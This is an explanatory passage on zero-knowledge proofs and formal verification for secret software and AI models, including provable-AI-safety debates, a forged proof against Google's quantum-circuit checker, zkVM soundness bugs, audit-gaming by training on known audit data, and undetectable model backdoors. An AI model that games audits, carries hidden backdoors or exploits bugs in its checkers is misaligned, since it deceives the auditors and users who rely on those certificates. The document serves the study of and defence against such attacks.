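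One test case is a device that tries to open a connection. It waits up to 63 ticks for a reply, then tries again with a limit of 127, then with 255, and then gives up. While it waits, the ranking function is 513 − 256 × (retries so far) + (ticks left). Each tick lowers this value by 1. A retry also lowers it, even though the new wait may be longer. For example, the value is 257 at the end of the second wait and at most 256 at the start of the third.

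The verifier has to check all this without seeing the system. In the simpler of two methods, both parties use the public information to list every transition that would violate a condition. The prover then shows that the committed system contains none of them. This method works for systems with up to about 4,000 states.

For larger systems, Berrang and colleagues work with the rules that generate the transitions, which must be linear inequalities. They use Farkas' lemma, a result published in 1902: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, adding suitable multiples of them gives an absurdity such as 0 ≤ −1. The payment program shows how. For a payment to make *left* negative, two inequalities would have to hold:

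*a* − *left* ≤ 0  and  *left* − *a* ≤ −1

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no amounts satisfy both. The multipliers, here 1 and 1, can serve as a witness of this, even though there are infinitely many possible amounts.

The time and memory this method needs depend on the number of rules rather than the number of states. For DHCP, the protocol that assigns network addresses to devices, a model with about 3,600 states took as long as one with almost two million. A scheduler for five processes has only about 1,200 states, but it produced more than 38,000 conditions, and the prover ran out of memory.

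| System | Public | Secret | Largest case proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKUNSAT (Luo and colleagues) | Program, formula, size of the certificate | Resolution proof | A program with decimal arithmetic, 64,000 steps | 3 h 6 min |
| ZKSMT (Luick and colleagues) | Number of steps, uses of each rule | SMT proof | A formula from a program analyser, 200,000 steps | About 3 h |
| zkPi (Laufer and colleagues) | Theorem, axioms, some definitions | Lean proof | Correctness of a sorting program | 49 min |
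| Zero-knowledge model checking (Berrang and colleagues) | Specification, ranking function, commitment | The system | DHCP model, almost 2 million states | 25 min |

These methods can handle a driver, a sorting routine or a protocol, so they may also work for a payment limit or a small sandbox monitor. None of the tests involved neural network weights. Researchers use other certificates for those, which are discussed later.

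### Tying the theorem to the committed program

When the program is secret, the verifier also has to know that the certificate is about that program. ZKUNSAT can hide both the formula and the proof, but Luo and colleagues leave open how to show that a hidden formula describes a particular hidden program. Luick and colleagues present ZKSMT as another way to hide the formula and the proof, but Berrang and colleagues group it with systems that prove public statements.

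The gap matters because a dishonest prover can make up the formula if it is secret, as Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) explain in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*. For example, the prover could add the clauses "*x*" and "not *x*". The formula would then have no solution whatever the program did, and the resolution proof would still be valid.

To fix this, they split the formula into a secret part, which describes the vendor's chip design, and a public part, which contains the specification and the claim that something goes wrong. Further checks on both parts prevent the prover from forging the formula. Shen and colleagues apply this to circuits without memory. They feed the same inputs to the secret circuit and to a public reference circuit, and prove that the outputs never differ. Their test cases include a component of AES, the standard encryption method. At the end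 of the sale, the vendor opens the commitment, so the buyer can check that the design they receive is the one the proof covered. Customers of an AI service can't make this check because they never receive the program.

Berrang and colleagues build the commitment into the statement, which prevents the prover from swapping the system during or after the proof. But in their tests, the prover commits to a model, such as a set of rules that describe DHCP, and not to the software on a device. Someone would still have to show that the software follows the model. Laufer and colleagues imagine a simpler arrangement for ordinary software, in which users download the executable file with a safety theorem and a proof, and check the proof before they run the file. The source code stays secret, but the users have the file that the theorem is about.

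The specification can also be too weak. In the list example, if it left out the rule that nothing may be missing from the output, a function that always returned an empty list would meet it, because an empty list has no duplicates and nothing added. The verifier can guard against this by reading the specification, which is one reason to keep it public.

Berrang and colleagues warn that the specification or the certificate may instead be so detailed that a reader could reconstruct the system from it, and they leave this as an open problem. In the chip example, the vendor can safely publish exactly what the circuit computes, because the valuable secret is how to compute it with few gates. But an AI company's secret may be what its program does.

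### Why "no vulnerabilities" is not a specification

The payment program provably never lets *spent* exceed 10, but an agent can use it to pay out $1,010. The agent first asks to pay −1,000. The program accepts because −1,000 is less than 10, and *left* rises to 1,010 while *spent* falls to −1,000. If the bank ignores the negative payment, no money moves. The agent then asks to pay 1,010, and the program accepts, bringing *spent* to exactly 10. The proof is still correct, but the specification limits only the variable *spent*, while the company wanted to limit the money leaving its account.

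When code is public, a proof and a human review can each catch flaws the other misses. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the program accepts negative amounts. When the code is secret, the verifier sees only a commitment and a proof, so the specification has to exclude every flaw by itself.

Requiring *a* ≥ 0 would fix this flaw, but a claim of "no vulnerabilities" would also have to exclude every other kind, and there is no complete list. People use the word for memory errors, leaked passwords, ways around a login and many other things, and they add new types when attackers find them. A company can prove the absence only of types that somebody has defined, because Check needs a specification S for each one.

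Every definition also depends on a model of the machine. The proof about the payment program assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. Many processors store a number in 32 bits and wrap around when a result does not fit. On such a machine, a request for −2,147,483,637 followed by one for −2,147,483,643 brings *spent* to 16, which violates even the company's own specification.

The usual models leave out some flaws. A login program might compare a password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, but its response time reveals how many characters were correct, and a model that doesn't include time can't represent that leak. Spectre, an attack published in 2018, reads secrets through traces left by instructions that a processor runs in advance and then discards. Code that met every earlier definition of memory safety could still be vulnerable to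 it. A compiler can also introduce a flaw that the source code doesn't have, as with the image-darkening program mentioned earlier.

A vendor could use a proof to support a more modest claim, such as "this compiled file has none of these four kinds of memory error on this model of the processor". That would still be valuable, because memory errors are common and dangerous. However, the claim can go out of date even if the program doesn't change.

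### The dispute over provable AI safety

Some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs of this kind. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a safety specification, and a proof that the AI system meets the specification within the model.

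The case for this approach is that tests cover only a sample of situations, and a capable adversary, which may be the AI system itself, will look for the ones they missed. A proof covers every situation in the formal model, and nobody has to trust its author. If an AI system writes both a program and a proof, a small, simple checker can verify the proof even if the AI system is far more capable than the people using it.

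In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people worry about are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

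Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Other harms are hard to define. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a rule against misinformation has to do more than forbid false content.

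A reader replied on the same page that this is a straw man, because nobody needs to simulate a body to prove that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens. The reader quoted other narrow goals from the proposals, such as computers that no one can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time.

The reply is right about these examples, since each mostly concerns what a device does with digital inputs. But the proposals also include the broader goal. Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as wanting proof that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". A synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a list does not meet that goal, because a newly designed virus would not be on the list. Flaw types that nobody has named pose the same problem. Dickson's objections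 do little against narrow guarantees, which can remove particular routes to harm, but are much stronger against a guarantee that no harm will occur.

Supporters of provable safety have since conceded many of Dickson's specific points, including that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of real obstacles. They argue that the situation is changing because defenders will face much stronger adversaries and AI is getting better at mathematics. By early 2025, they expected AI to soon make verified software and hardware widely available.

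The mathematical part of this prediction has held up well. AI systems now write long, machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. Work that once took specialists years, such as finding the invariants of an operating-system kernel and proving that they hold, should take much less effort. That weakens the argument that formal verification is too laborious for ordinary software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but says this does not replace work on AI safety.

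Better proof-writing helps less with the objections to models and specifications. An AI system asked to prove "*spent* ≤ 10" for the payment program would succeed, and the proof would not reveal the negative amounts. AI can also help translate people's intentions into formal specifications, but someone then has to check the translation. A proof checker can't do this, because it compares the proof only with the formal statement and not with what the company meant.

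Checkers also need to be more reliable when proofs are easy to produce. Wang and colleagues warn that a bug in their hand-written checker could allow a malicious proof of any statement. An AI system that searches hard for something the checker will accept might find such a bug before it finds a real proof. Other people can run a public proof through a second, independent checker, but if the proof is secret, they have to rely on the checker inside the circuit.

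Hiding a long proof also takes a lot of computation. Laufer and colleagues used one of Lean's automatic tools to prove a simple fact about true and false values, and the proof needed 4,060 inferences, compared with 741 for a proof written without the tool. Lean's kernel can check either version quickly, but in zkPi the circuit grows with every inference, so a company that wanted to hide an AI-written proof would first have to shorten it.

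## Google's quantum-circuit proof: a valid proof from faulty code

When the evidence behind a proof is secret, the verifier depends on the program that checks that evidence. In spring 2026, Google published zero-knowledge proofs about secret quantum circuits. A security firm then got the same checking program to accept a claim about a better circuit that did not exist.

### Why Google kept the circuits secret

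Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. To forge a signature, an attacker has to work out a private key from a public one, which is infeasible on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's 1994 algorithm. No such computer exists yet, and how soon one arrives depends partly on the computing resources the attack needs. Researchers measure these mainly in qubits, the machine's units of memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

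*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits that need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Each logical qubit combines many physical qubits to correct errors. The team estimates that the machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier work suggested. It could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

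Researchers in this field normally publish their circuits. Google's team decided that doing so might help attackers, but worried that figures without evidence would look unscientific and could panic cryptocurrency owners. A zero-knowledge proof let the team support its figures while keeping the circuits secret. Succinct, which makes SP1, the zkVM that Google used, describes this in *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* as the first use of such a proof to disclose a new vulnerability. Cheesecloth's test cases, by comparison, were all flaws that were already public.

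### What the program checked

The attack consists mostly of 28 repetitions of a step called point addition, which combines two points on the curve. Google's proofs cover a single point addition, and the total gate count is calculated from that. In the more compact circuit, each addition takes at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, plus 196,608 to look up values in tables. Twenty-eight additions take at most about 81 million gates, within the stated 90 million.

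Google wrote a checking program in the language Rust and ran it inside SP1. The program took the secret circuit as its input and did four things:

1. It published a hash of the circuit as a commitment.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pseudorandom test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answer.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked that they stayed within the published limits.

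Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, so Google used a restricted kind that they can simulate.

Proving that the circuit is right on every input would have required a certificate like those described in the previous section. Google claims only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, which is enough because Shor's algorithm still usually works if a few of the additions are wrong. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 independent random tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The prover can't pick easy tests, because the tests depend on the circuit and any change to it produces new ones.

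Random tests can therefore support a conclusion about untested inputs, provided that the conclusion covers most inputs rather than all. The insurance company's auditor could not reason this way as easily, because nobody can randomly sample claims that customers have not made yet.

A prover can still generate many versions of a circuit and keep one that passes. Adding two operations that cancel each other out changes the circuit's bytes, and therefore its tests, without changing what it computes. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would need more than 2¹²⁸ attempts to pass, but one that is wrong on 0.1% passes about once in 8,000 attempts. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest that used Google's test method, in which people and AI agents competed to design more efficient circuits. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 were mainly searches for a more favourable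 set of tests. An adapted version of the best circuit from July failed on about 0.2% of 100,000 new random inputs.

Such a circuit would still meet Google's standard, which allows errors on up to 1% of inputs. Passing on all 9,024 test inputs does not prove that a circuit is correct on every possible input. In a companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), the contest's organisers and participants call a pass "finite-sample evidence, not an all-input proof".

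### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's paper, the security firm Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, presented a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. The figures are upper limits for one point addition:

| Proof | Total operations | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer gates | 17,000,000 | 1,425 | 2,100,000 |
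| Google, fewer qubits | 17,000,000 | 1,175 | 2,700,000 |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 8,300,000 | 1,164 | 0 |

No such quantum circuit existed. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found faults in the checking program that let it accept a file that did not describe a valid circuit.

One fault was that the program never checked the operation types in the secret file. The file lists the circuit's operations and gives the type of each as a number. If a number matches no known type, the rules of Rust don't determine what the program does. Ryan studied the compiled program and found that it could carry out an operation without counting it. The forged file really uses 5,980,691 Toffoli operations, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits.

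The program also failed to check that the inputs and the output of an operation were different qubits. Every gate in a quantum circuit must be reversible, so that the state before it can be worked out from the state after it. An operation that uses one qubit in two roles can break this rule and erase information. Erasing information makes the task much easier, because a real quantum circuit has to undo its intermediate results step by step instead of overwriting them as ordinary software can.

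The forgery still took skill because the program's other checks worked, so the file had to give the right answer on all 9,024 inputs. Ryan's first working version used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's compact circuit. Ryan needed a division method that used fewer qubits to bring the number down to 1,164.

Specialists would have distrusted a Toffoli count of zero, since a quantum circuit without Toffoli gates can't multiply two numbers held in its qubits. But Ryan could have chosen any limit for the proof, and a claim of two million gates would have looked like a modest improvement on Google's result.

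### What the forged proof established

Let G be the compiled checking program, C the secret file and *h* the published hash. Leaving out the resource limits, the proof establishes this:

SHA-256(C) = *h*  and  G(C) = accept

For the forged file, both parts are true. SP1 ran G correctly, and the proof had the same verification key as Google's own proofs. The key identifies the program, so Trail of Bits had not swapped in a more lenient one. But readers would have concluded that C was a quantum circuit that met the stated limits. That follows only if G accepts only such circuits, which the proof does not establish.

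The payment program in the previous section met its specification, but the specification was too weak. In Google's case, everyone agreed on what a valid circuit was, but the code didn't enforce that definition. Reading the source code would have revealed the missing checks, but not what the program would do with an invalid number. Ryan had to work that out from the compiled file, which is the file the proof is about.

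Secrecy made the faults more serious. If C had been public, other researchers could have loaded it into their own simulators and noticed the invalid operations. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the file secret even when the prover is dishonest, so only the forger can see it.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the secret file comes from the prover, the one party the verifier has reason not to trust. The checking program therefore has to treat the file as a possible attack, even though programmers often trust files that their own tools have produced. The same applies to a program that reads a company's secret model and counts how many test cases the model gets right. If a malformed weights file could change the count, the company could prove any accuracy it liked.

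### How the need for speed removes safety checks

Rust normally prevents many errors of this kind, but programmers can switch off some of its protections in blocks of code marked "unsafe". Google's program used unsafe code to read the secret file. Trail of Bits presumes this was to save computation.

Checks take far more computation in a zkVM than on an ordinary computer, because the prover has to prove every instruction. Google's program ran for billions of processor cycles, which SP1 divided into pieces of about four million instructions and proved one by one. A check that takes one instruction per operation adds 17 million instructions each time the program goes through the circuit. An ordinary processor runs those in a few milliseconds, but SP1 has to prove about four more pieces.

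Developers therefore have a reason to remove any check that never fails. A check against cheating never fails in their own tests, because an honest prover's file is always valid. The saving may also be smaller than it appears, since both missing checks concern the file itself and the program would need to run them only once, before the simulation starts.

### The patch, and better evidence for the claim

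Google corrected the program and published new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits stresses that the faults did not affect Google's scientific claims, and that the forgery showed only that someone could have lied, not that Google had.

Independent support came on June 1, when the French researcher André Schrottenloher published the preprint *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which openly describes similar circuits. The more compact one uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, according to Long and colleagues. By late July, their contest had produced an open circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. The contest set a slightly easier task, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but a version adapted to the full attack also used fewer qubits and gates than Google's compact circuit. Anyone can inspect and run these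 circuits, so they provide better evidence than the proofs do that such an attack is possible with this many qubits and gates.

Craig Gidney of Google, who found the original improvement, had not expected the secret to last, because an earlier paper from the same team had already described the main technique. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) gives three further reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to share such research. Announcing a secret solution draws many more people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney concludes that researchers should publish openly.

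These objections concern keeping a discovery secret for a long time, and would matter less to a company that wants to hide its model weights. The faults in the checking program matter in both cases. Ryan found them only because Google had published the program with good documentation, which is a strong argument for keeping the checker public even when the file it checks is secret. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but move it, in this case from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems.

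### Faults in the proof system itself

A fault in a checking program allows false claims only about what that program checks. A fault in the zkVM underneath can allow them about every program that runs on it. (Google's proof has an unusual weakness at this level: its final step relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind it warns about could forge it.)

Sheoran and Wik, of the security firm OtterSec, report in *Unfaithful claims* that they could forge proofs in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. All six made the same mistake with the random points at which a verifier tests the prover's equations. The prover must not know these points before fixing its claims. If the two parties exchange messages, the verifier can wait until then to choose them. For a proof that anyone can check later, the prover computes the points as a hash of everything it has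 fixed so far. This is the Fiat–Shamir method, and Google's program used the same idea to derive its test inputs from the circuit.

In all six systems, the hash left out some of the values the verifier later relied on. A dishonest prover could compute the points first and choose those values afterwards. Suppose the final check simplifies to 3*V* + 2 = 14, where *V* is part of the claim and the numbers 3 and 2 depend on the hash. If the hash covered *V*, any change to *V* would also change the equation. Because it doesn't, the prover can solve the equation and claim that *V* is 4, whatever the program computed. With this method, an attacker could "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

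Sheoran and Wik offer several explanations for why six teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the version with messages and leave out what to hash. Modern zkVMs have many layers, and the developers of each may assume that another layer handles the hashing. Every hash takes time, so developers are tempted to skip values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they use an honest prover.

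Each repair took a line or two of code. Four of the teams responded within a week, and the last repair came in March 2026, about four months after the report. To prevent such mistakes, Sheoran and Wik recommend software that automatically includes in the hash every value the prover sends. This does not cover the public inputs, which reach the verifier separately. Binius64 was built largely in this way and left them out of the hash. Auditors should therefore trace each value that the prover controls and check that it enters the hash before the points that depend on it. A formally verified verifier (see the section on FlashProve) could rule out such omissions, but it would not have caught the faults in Google's checking program.

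A zkVM can also test incomplete equations even if it chooses its random points correctly, as OpenVM did when it accepted a number too large for twelve bits. Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, mostly from security audits. Of these, 28 allowed a dishonest prover to prove something false. The other nine made the zkVM crash or give a wrong result on a legitimate program.

The 28 are hard to find because the program's output is correct whenever the prover is honest. Finding one requires falsifying the record of a run and checking whether it still satisfies the equations, but a record contains millions of values, and random changes almost never hit the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore used the processor's specification and the structure of the proofs to draw up 60 rules that every such system must enforce. Their tool generates programs that trigger a rule, then alters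 the record near the step where the rule applies. It found 25 of the 37 known bugs, while the best earlier tool found five in the same time.

It found 14 new bugs in four of the six systems. Three of the four had independently broken the same simple rule, that one register must always contain zero. A forged proof looks just like a genuine one, so nobody can tell from a proof whether someone exploited such a bug before it was fixed.

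The tool found no new bugs in SP1, which Google used and which helps to secure more than $5.5 billion in digital assets. This is only weak evidence that SP1 has no others, because the tool missed seven of the nine known bugs there. Of the 12 known bugs it missed across all six systems, five required coordinated changes to several values, and the other seven involved parts specific to one system. Wen and colleagues propose to extend the tool so that it alters related values together, and to add rules for individual systems.

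## Audit certificates for models: scores, fairness, robustness and hidden behaviour

Even if the proof system and the checking program have no faults, somebody has to decide what to prove about a model. The simplest choice is its score on a test. Developers publish such scores for their new models, but when the weights are secret, outsiders usually have to take the scores on trust. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a company could prove them instead. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.)

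### Proving a benchmark score

A company publishes a hash of its weights as a commitment, runs the model on a public test and makes a proof of inference for each answer. Every proof includes the hash, so anyone can check that the same weights produced all the answers, and then count how many are right. The company can instead publish only the score, with a proof that the count is correct. Withholding the answers stops competitors from using them to train a copy of the model, but it also hides information that outsiders could use. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals that it works much better on white and male faces.

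Their software converts models from a common file format into proof circuits, so it works for many kinds of model. The slowest model to prove in their tests was a language model with only 250,000 weights. Proving a single token (a word or part of a word) took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB key. At that speed, a test with 10,000 one-token answers would have taken one machine 322 days. Provers for language models are now far faster, as the next section describes.

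A proven score shows that a good model exists, but not that it is the one answering customers. South and colleagues therefore let customers challenge an answer after they receive it. The company must then prove that the committed weights produce that output for that input. The company doesn't have to prove every answer this way, but each proof covers only the answer that was challenged.

Random challenges can provide statistical evidence about the rest. If 1% of a company's answers differ from those of the committed model, 300 random challenges will miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If one answer in 10,000 differs, the same number of challenges will miss them all 97% of the time. Challenges are therefore much more likely to expose a company that routinely serves a cheaper model than one that serves it to only a few chosen customers.

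### Commit, certify, serve

Schemes of this kind follow a common chain, in which *M* is the secret model and *S* is the audit data:

1. **Commit.** The company publishes *c* = Commit(*M*; *r*).
2. **Certify.** It proves that the model behind *c* passes an agreed test on *S*, for example that it gets at most 5% of the cases wrong.
3. **Serve.** When a customer sends an input *x* and gets back *y*, the company proves that *M*(*x*) = *y* for the model behind the same *c*.

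An accepted proof from the second step, together with the commitment, is an audit certificate. The chain ensures that every answer with a valid proof is one the certified model would have given, although it does not show what is running on the company's servers.

Luck and colleagues show that this chain can hold perfectly while the certificate misleads everyone who relies on it.

### Good on the audit data, bad on new data

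For accuracy, Luck and colleagues express the gap between a fixed list of cases and new ones with two properties, roughly as follows, where *t* is the highest error rate allowed:

*f*(*M*, *S*) = yes  if *M* gets at most a share *t* of the cases in *S* wrong

*F*(*M*) = yes  if *M* gets a new case from *D* wrong with probability at most *t*

Here *D* is the distribution that cases come from, such as all the claims an insurance company might receive. The list *S* is part of the public statement, so soundness guarantees *f* only for that list. The auditor can use statistics to infer *F* from *f* only if *S* is a random sample from *D* that is independent of the model. If the company sees *S* before it commits, it can choose a model that depends on *S*, and the inference fails.

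In the attack, a company that knows the audit data exploits this by constructing training data that teaches a model to do well on the audit cases and behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. In another, the model's approval rates for men and women were almost equal in the audit, but on new cases it decided almost entirely by sex.

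A proof that the company trained the model correctly wouldn't reveal the attack, because the company runs the training correctly on manipulated data. Standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data also failed to detect it. The attack can work even when the company knows only part of the audit data.

Most of these experiments used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. Luck and colleagues prove that the attack works on decision trees, but their evidence for neural networks is preliminary and the effect was smaller. On employment data, networks averaged 88.8% accuracy in the audit and 69.8% on new cases. That gap would still be enough to let an unacceptable model pass.

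Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of these, the company chooses or supplies the data that the certificate depends on. The other three don't specify when the company sees the audit data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable.

The remaining three resist the attack in different ways. One makes the company commit to its model before the client reveals the test. OATH keeps checking fairness on customers' real queries. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) issues a separate certificate for each customer's case, so it needs no audit dataset. But none of the three formally guarantees anything about cases it hasn't checked.

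The scheme of South and colleagues was not among the nine, but it has the same weakness when the benchmark is public, because a company can train on the test before it commits. They suggest that a regulator could keep a benchmark secret.

### Commit first, then sample

The repair is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases from *D* and reveals them. The company then proves its score on those cases. Since the model was fixed before the cases were drawn, it cannot depend on them.

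The auditor can now draw a conclusion about new cases with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For *n* independent cases, the probability that the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by at least δ is no more than

e^(−2*n*δ²)

Suppose the model gets 96% of 10,000 fresh cases right. Setting the expression to 1% gives δ = √(ln 100 / 20,000), or about 0.015, so the auditor can be 99% confident that the true accuracy is at least about 94.5%. To halve the margin, the auditor would need four times as many cases, and the company would have to prove the model's answer to each.

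This is a useful guarantee about the average case, but it says little about rare ones. Suppose that one input in a million triggers a serious fault. The probability that at least one of the 10,000 cases triggers it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Even then, a single wrong answer would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The auditor would need about three million cases for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce the fault about 100 times, and an attacker who knew the trigger could cause it at will.

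The guarantee also requires the audit cases to resemble those customers will send. An insurance company receives different claims after a flood, so a certificate from the year before may no longer apply. The company also sees the cases during the audit, so the auditor can't reuse them for the next version of the model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, auditing customers' queries continuously, or hiding the audit data from the company with further cryptography.

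Auditors should also limit the number of attempts, because a company could otherwise keep trying until a model passed, as some contestants did with quantum circuits. If 100 different bad models each have a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

Fresh test cases from an auditor cannot establish some properties. One example is differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's data had much influence on the model. Test cases cannot establish this because it depends on the training data, which the company chooses.

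### Robustness: one certificate for a region of inputs

Sampling can miss rare inputs, but some certificates cover every input in a region. A model is locally robust at an input *x₀* if small changes to *x₀* don't change its decision:

for every *x* within distance ε of *x₀*, *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x₀*)

The two-weight model from the beginning shows how one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Its weights are (3, 5), and it returns 11 for the input (2, 1). Suppose a bank approves a loan if the output is at least 10, and each input may change by up to 0.1. Both weights are positive, so the output is lowest when both inputs are as low as possible, at (1.9, 0.9), where it is 5.7 + 4.5 = 10.2. The bank would therefore approve every application within that range, and it could prove this without revealing the weights.

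Large networks are harder because each neuron passes its sum through a nonlinear function. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that handles this with an established method called CROWN. For each neuron, CROWN calculates the range of sums that can occur and encloses the function between two straight lines over that range. Straight lines are easy to combine, so CROWN can use the limits on one layer to calculate limits on the next, until it reaches the output.

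The company has to prove that each pair of lines encloses the curve. For the S-shaped functions that some networks use, checking four specific points per line is enough. The gap between a line and the curve can be smallest only at the two ends of the range or where the curve is as steep as the line, which happens at most twice. Checking arbitrary points wouldn't be enough, even if there were many, because the curve could cross the line between two of them. As with the invariants discussed earlier, the company can search for good lines outside the proof and prove only these checks.

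The largest networks tested have 2.9 million weights and recognise handwritten digits. A proof takes about four to six minutes to produce and 10 to 14 seconds to verify. These times are for versions of the protocols without the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues expect that adding it would increase the times by only a small constant factor.

Each certificate covers the region around one input, so each new image needs its own. CROWN can fail to certify a robust network, because its straight-line bounds allow for outputs that the network never produces. Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on images that CROWN had already certified. The proof covers the rounded weights, and the evidence that rounding does no harm comes from experiments. The network's layout is public, although a company could disguise it with dummy layers.

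### Two kinds of fairness certificate

FairProof treats fairness as a form of robustness. A customer receives a decision and a number ε. The certificate guarantees that the decision would have been the same for any value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, even if the customer's other details had also changed by up to ε. To find ε, the company sets the sensitive attribute to each possible value, calculates how far the other details can move without changing the decision, and takes the smallest distance.

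Yadav and colleagues tested this on tiny networks with two hidden layers, for example of eight and two neurons. On a German credit dataset, each certificate took a little over a minute. The method divides the input space into pieces on which the network behaves like a linear formula, then moves from piece to piece until it reaches one where the decision changes. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Yadav and colleagues say the method may be impractical for very large models.

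A model can earn good certificates of this kind and still treat groups very differently. If it ignores sex but penalises part-time work, changing a woman's recorded sex won't change her result, although women as a group may fare worse.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, instead certify a limit on the gap between two groups:

| P(approval, given group 0) − P(approval, given group 1) |

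They calculate the limit from the weights and from aggregate facts about the two groups, such as average incomes published by a census bureau. In the two-weight model, for example, if group 0 is on average 0.2 higher than group 1 on the first input and 0.1 lower on the second, the average outputs differ by 3 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.1, whoever the individual members are. For a deep network, the aggregates give only an upper limit, and that limit also depends on how far individuals are from their group's average and how much each layer can amplify differences.

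This method needs no audit dataset and no proofs of inference, so it scales much further. Zhang and colleagues certified a network with 47 million weights in under six minutes. The certificate holds for any population that matches the aggregates, so it doesn't apply to the bank's applicants if they differ from the census.

| System | What the proof shows | What it covers | Example from the tests | Time to produce |
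|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A score | A fixed list of cases | Language model, 250,000 weights | 46 min per token |
| FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) | A decision doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute | One customer and similar cases | Network with two tiny hidden layers | About 1 min |
| FairZK (Zhang and colleagues) | A limit on the gap between two groups | Populations with the stated aggregates | Network, 47 million weights | 5 min 43 s |
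| PANDA (Zhong and colleagues) | Small changes don't alter a decision | The region around one input | Network, 2.9 million weights | 4–6 min |

The company also has to choose a definition of fairness. Zhang and colleagues list eight, and a model can meet one while failing another. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people. It satisfies "equal opportunity", which compares approval rates among people who would repay, because it approves all of them in both groups. But the overall approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points by the formula above. A certificate that a model is "fair" therefore means little without the definition used.

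### Backdoors that an audit cannot find

A model may behave badly on cases the audit left out. A backdoor is worse, because somebody puts it there deliberately and knows how to trigger it. For example, a firm hired to train a bank's loan model could build in a secret rule that guarantees approval when an applicant makes a tiny change to the form, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could later sell applicants the change they need.

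*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that backdoors planted in a model can be impossible to detect in practice. The results depend on what the investigator can see.

Any model can be given a backdoor that an investigator cannot feasibly detect by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. Without the key, nobody limited to such tests can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does.

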